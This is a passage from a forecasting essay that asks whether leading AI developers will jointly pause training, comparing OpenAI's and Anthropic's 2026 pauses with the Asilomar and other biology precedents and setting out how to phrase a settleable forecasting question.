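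Whether Anthropic's pauses count as compliance depends on why it made them. It had discovered similar incidents of its own, so it had reason to suspend risky training regardless of what OpenAI did. Its August pause came soon after OpenAI's but covered less. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not announce training pauses in the same months, although Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. A prediction that the other developers would follow OpenAI would have been mostly wrong, with Anthropic a partial exception.

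Duration was easier to estimate, at least for a company acting alone. Such a company loses money and competitive position with each week of delay, and it decides for itself when the problem is fixed, so a forecaster had good reason to expect a pause of weeks. OpenAI's August and September pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, whereas the pauses on flu research, which depended on governments agreeing on rules, had overrun by months or years. No specific fault prompted Anthropic's delay, so its end does not depend on a specific repair. In early December an outsider might have given a 35% chance that Anthropic would extend the delay beyond January. Amodei had said publicly that it might, but by then OpenAI's next models would be closer.

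## How far the biology cases carry over to AI developers

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each interrupted some of their own work, but no two leading developers had agreed to stop the same thing. A forecaster who wants to know whether they will has almost no record within AI to consult, so it is natural to turn to biology. The argument from analogy has three premises and a conclusion:

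1. Certain signs came before restraint in biology. Leading researchers voiced alarm about their own work, some event made the danger urgent, and people who could have gone ahead said they would wait.
2. The same signs have appeared among AI developers.
3. A sign that raised the probability of restraint in biology raises it by about as much in AI.
4. Forecasters should therefore raise their probability of restraint among AI developers.

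### Testing the premises

All of these signs came before the 1974 moratorium, but biologists had raised three earlier alarms without anyone publicly asking for a stop. Agreement among leading scientists matched the outcomes of the biology cases better than any other factor, although there were only four cases. The premise is therefore more plausible when the sign is agreement among the people who would have to stop than when it is alarm in general.

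AI resembled the biology cases more closely in 2026 than in 2015. In 2015, Grace compared Asilomar with efforts to reduce the risks of AI and found that eminent biologists had led Asilomar, whereas AI researchers rarely led the AI efforts. By 2026, the chief scientists and chief executives of leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace, so this difference had largely disappeared.

Some of the resemblance is superficial, though. Making Science Public's blog post *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) uses the philosopher John Searle's distinction between commissives, in which speakers bind themselves to do something, and directives, in which they try to get someone else to act. The post classes the 1975 Asilomar statement as a commissive, because the scientists undertook not to proceed without containment. A 2025 anniversary conference at the same place produced 27 "entreaties", each of which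 needed the support of only 10% of participants and bound nobody. Berg's 1974 letter was both a commissive and a directive, since its signatories asked others to join them in waiting. The AI employees' statement of July 2026 was a directive to the US government. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators was a commissive, but it concerned inspection rather than stopping.

The 1974 letter asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and NIH did, so the post's further claim that a directive gives regulators nothing to ratify goes too far. But a promise is better evidence of what the signatories themselves will do than a request is.

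The hardest premise to defend is that a sign means as much in AI as in biology. To take invented numbers, suppose that in biology public alarm from leading researchers appears in 40% of the episodes that end in a joint stop and in 10% of the others. Its likelihood ratio is 4, which would raise a base rate of 5% to about 17%. AI companies, however, might talk about slowing down whether or not they intend to, because such talk pleases employees and regulators. In that case the alarm might appear in 40% of AI episodes of both kinds and tell a forecaster nothing. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should use a ratio of

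0.4 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 1.6,

which raises 5% only to about 8%. An even chance that the analogy fails removes about three-quarters of the increase.

### Differences between the fields

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, a newspaper column, attributes the restraint on mirror bacteria to five conditions. The field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had been invested, the community was small, no state had staked its competitive position on the work, and the pioneers were willing to give it up. The column argues that all five had to hold at once and that AI meets none of them. A single case can't show that every condition was necessary, and in 1974 biologists paused without agreeing on how bad the harm might be. The list still helps show where the fields differ.

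#### Few firms instead of many laboratories

The virologist Michael Imperiale recalled on Michigan Public (2025) that very few people did recombinant DNA work in 1975, which made it easier to control. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Loke quotes, thought that a larger field and commercial pressure would make a similar consensus far harder today. Loke answered that AI as a whole may be too big a field to govern itself, but that few groups are trying to build AI with general human abilities.

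A handful of decision-makers can agree quickly, as the four biggest laboratories did in the nine hours Berkowitz described, but each refusal also matters more in a small group. The other 99 lose little if one of a hundred laboratories carries on, whereas one of five companies may take the lead by doing so. Compliance therefore depends heavily on the least willing company, and a forecaster would learn more from talking to someone at Meta or xAI than from reading more of Amodei's essays.

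#### Revenue and private capital

Commercial revenue mainly affects whether developers comply with a norm of self-restraint and how long it lasts. A biologist who put off an experiment in 1974 risked losing credit for a discovery but kept her salary, while an AI company that stops training risks losing customers. Maas noted in his Verfassungsblog essay that developers had found it easier to abandon technologies that offered no profitable uses during development, and AI offers many.

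Grace found that companies followed the recombinant DNA rules more rigorously than most universities, partly because they had more money to spend on safety. This is good evidence that AI companies will accept safeguards they can afford, but it gives little reason to expect them to stop work.

Revenue also makes a call for restraint harder to interpret. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares days before its June report on pausing. The sale raised $81.3 billion in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in September it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. This decision is better evidence of sincerity, provided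 OpenAI would otherwise have been ready to sell shares.

AI developers have no public funder like NIH that can withhold their money. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes computing power as a substitute, because AI systems that do research need a lot of it. Scientific American noted that the same dependence on massive infrastructure makes a slowdown harder to monitor or enforce. A large data centre is easy to find, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the machines are training a new model or serving customers. Someone must also be willing to cut off the supply, and the companies that provide chips and computing time profit from selling them.

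Without a public funder, compliance is less certain, and a pause is less likely to lead to lasting rules unless a legislature acts. An Axios column reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

#### Rivalry between states

Rivalry between the United States and China makes a joint stop less likely, but it has not prevented a company from pausing alone for a week or two. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, the Singapore professor Jungpil Hahn took Anthropic's June proposal seriously but judged a worldwide pause "structurally unlikely".

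The fission physicists are a closer precedent for AI developers than the biologists are. In 1940 American physicists stopped publishing fission research because they feared Germany, but that fear also gave them a reason to work faster. A forecaster who expects national rivalry to affect AI in the same way should predict more secrecy and a lower chance of a halt.

#### Secrecy

A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have been exposed by publishing the work, but AI companies can profit from a model without explaining how they made it. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* noted that OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's training, citing competition and safety. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) contrasts the warning of the 1970s, which came from scientists and a national academy, with today's, which comes from very rich businessmen whose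 companies alone know and control the techniques.

Secrecy gives insiders an advantage on all four questions, particularly compliance and duration, as OpenAI's delay in disclosing its October restart showed.

#### Work that is hard to divide

Berg's committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment, and Grace reported that the committee kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. AI developers can't easily defer only a few types of work, because a single training run can improve a model's ability to write software, help with medicine and attack computer networks.

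Limiting the computing power for each training run would not be enough either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that better methods would keep raising capabilities under a fixed limit, so governments would have to forbid some research too. A wider ban makes developers less likely to comply, because they must give up more work and have more room to dispute what counts as a breach. It has less effect on calls for a slowdown, since people can make them without saying exactly what should stop.

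Anthropic has tried restricting one use of a model instead of its training. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes an experimental rule that the company announced on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, according to the column in Ya Libnan. Anthropic's rule is the nearest thing in AI to Berg's short list. Rivals could copy it without giving up a product, but compliance would be difficult to check from outside.

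#### Employees who can speak

Employees make a call for restraint more likely, and they can tell outsiders what the companies are debating. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI's risks, but the employees who signed the July 2026 statement still worked for the companies. The Axios column reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

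The scientists who signed Berg's letter ran laboratories and could stop their own experiments. Most AI employees can only persuade their managers, refuse a task or resign. Employees' views are therefore better evidence that there will be a call for restraint than that a company will comply, unless enough of the people needed for a training run are prepared to leave.

### Asilomar as a model and its critics

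People who recommend Asilomar to AI developers draw different lessons from it. Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*, presents it as a solution to a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. The draft treaty cites it as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibit research when they aren't sure they can contain the danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper arguing for regulation, uses it to show that risky research can continue under controls without a loss of progress.

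The treaty's claim is the best supported, since the participants at Asilomar agreed to keep deferring a few experiments. Fountain's comparison is partly fair, but the biologists solved a much easier problem, because most of them gave up little and had a date for reopening the discussion. The claim about controls is weaker. The paper cites decades of research without a documented public health incident, but if the hybrids were harmless, that record would have been the same without controls.

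The Future of Life Institute held a conference at the same venue, Asilomar, in January 2017, which produced the 23 Asilomar AI principles. They cover research, ethics and long-term issues, and thousands of people and organisations have since signed them. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, made three main objections. They argued that the principles promoted longtermism, a movement concerned with protecting people in the distant future, at the expense of people whom AI already harms. They also argued that limiting the conference to invited participants gave the wider public little chance to shape the agenda. Their third objection was that many of those behind the AI principles had money at stake in the technology, whereas publicly funded scientists had led the original Asilomar conference.

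Blue and Hogan also found the principles' wording vague. One principle calls for "constructive and healthy" exchange between researchers and policy-makers, and they asked what would count as healthy. This is the most useful criticism for a forecaster, because nobody can predict compliance with a principle that almost any conduct would satisfy. The 2023 pause letter cited the principles as widely endorsed, but no leading laboratory paused in response, so the signatures would have misled anyone who took them as a sign of coming restraint.

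Their own forecast was less successful. They argued that the industry's pursuit of profit left almost no prospect of a moratorium. There has been no joint moratorium, but OpenAI halted its own training twice in 2026 despite the profit motive. Later events can't settle their objection about present harms, because it is a dispute over priorities.

Critics make similar complaints about the original conference. Hurlbut argued that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually led to "reactive distrust". Berg warned in 2008 that publicly funded scientists needed to work out regulation with the public early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. In 2000 Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers from the 1975 conference, arranged a meeting to reconsider the model, which many of the original organisers attended. According to Blue and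 Hogan, participants agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos, who led the planning of the 2025 anniversary conference, identified three competing accounts of Asilomar. People remember it as a model of responsibility, as a needless disruption of science, or as an elitist exercise that shut others out. All three can be true, but the third matters most for predicting what AI companies will do. If scientists accepted limits partly to keep control of their own regulation, Asilomar is better evidence that AI companies will write rules for themselves than that they will stop development.

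David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made much the same accusation against Amodei's November proposals. He called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. The comparison with Asilomar is imperfect because many biologists in 1975 wanted to avoid legislation, whereas Amodei was asking for it, though a company may request a law that it doesn't expect to pass. El Español reported that the economist Paul Krugman had suggested another possible motive, that Altman and Musk had changed their minds because they expected the Democrats to gain power in Congress.

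New sets of principles are still being named after Asilomar. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (June 2026) called on developers to assess new capabilities before release and to support stronger oversight as risks grow. The seven principles forbid some uses, such as letting AI authorise a nuclear strike, but do not call for a halt to any training.

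### How a forecast can alter its outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about five AI companies could change the outcome, because all five may read it. If a company will pause only when it expects others to, a published prediction that they will pause could persuade it to go first. The prediction could also lead it to wait and leave its rivals with the disadvantages of pausing first.

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, all believe a published forecast that gives each firm the same probability of pausing. Each firm calculates how many of its two rivals it expects to pause, counting a rival that has already paused as 1 and any other rival as the published probability. A pauses if its total is at least 0.5, B if its total is at least 1, and C if its total is at least 1.5. Firms that pause do not restart.

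If each firm thinks any given rival has a 10% chance of pausing, it expects 0.2 of its two rivals to pause, which is too few for any firm to pause. At 30%, the expected number is 0.6, which is enough for A to pause. B then counts A as 1 and C as 0.3, and the total of 1.3 is enough for B to pause too. C sees that both rivals have paused and does the same.

Suppose instead that A wants someone to pause but would prefer it to be a rival. A then pauses only if it expects fewer than 0.5 rivals to pause, while B and C behave as before.

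| Published chance for each firm | Who pauses if A wants company | Who pauses if A prefers to wait for others |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nobody | All three |
| 30% | All three | Nobody |
| 60% | All three | B and C |

If firm A prefers to wait, a forecast that puts the chance of a pause at 10% frightens it into pausing, and firms B and C follow. A forecast of 30% reassures A, so it waits, but is too low to persuade B or C to pause. A forecaster who didn't know which kind of firm A was couldn't say whether publishing a higher number would make a pause more likely.

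Real companies have better information than a published number and won't all believe it, so the effect is probably much smaller than this. There is also no good evidence that the Polymarket price in October influenced Anthropic. But OpenAI's complaint that it did not know its rivals' safety standards suggests that expectations about rivals matter to it. A forecaster can limit the problem by recording an estimate privately before publishing it, and by asking what a company would do if a named rival had already stopped.

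### Writing a question that can be settled

There were enough partial halts in 2026 that two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether "an AI pause" occurred. A well-posed question specifies five things in advance.

| Element | What the wording must settle | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Which named companies count, and how many must act | Anthropic postponed pretraining without any rival doing the same |
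| Scope | Which stage of work stops, and which exceptions the question permits | Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during its delay |
| Minimum length | How many consecutive days, and when the count starts | OpenAI's pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, so a 30-day minimum would exclude both |
| Verification | Whether the company's own word is enough | OpenAI decided for itself that it was safe to resume |
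| Deadline | The last date for the halt, and a later date for the evidence | OpenAI disclosed its October restart three weeks afterwards |

A developer may go a month between large training runs because it lacks chips or data. To exclude such gaps, the question should also require that the developer interrupt or postpone a planned run and give safety as the reason.

One version of the question would be, "Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI interrupt or postpone pretraining of its next flagship model for at least 30 consecutive days between 1 January and 30 June 2027, on stated safety grounds, with an outside evaluator publicly confirming this by 31 July 2027?" In early December 2026, an outsider might reasonably have given this 4%. If the question required only seven days and accepted the company's own statement, 15% would be more reasonable, because OpenAI had already stopped twice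 for more than seven days and had announced both pauses itself.
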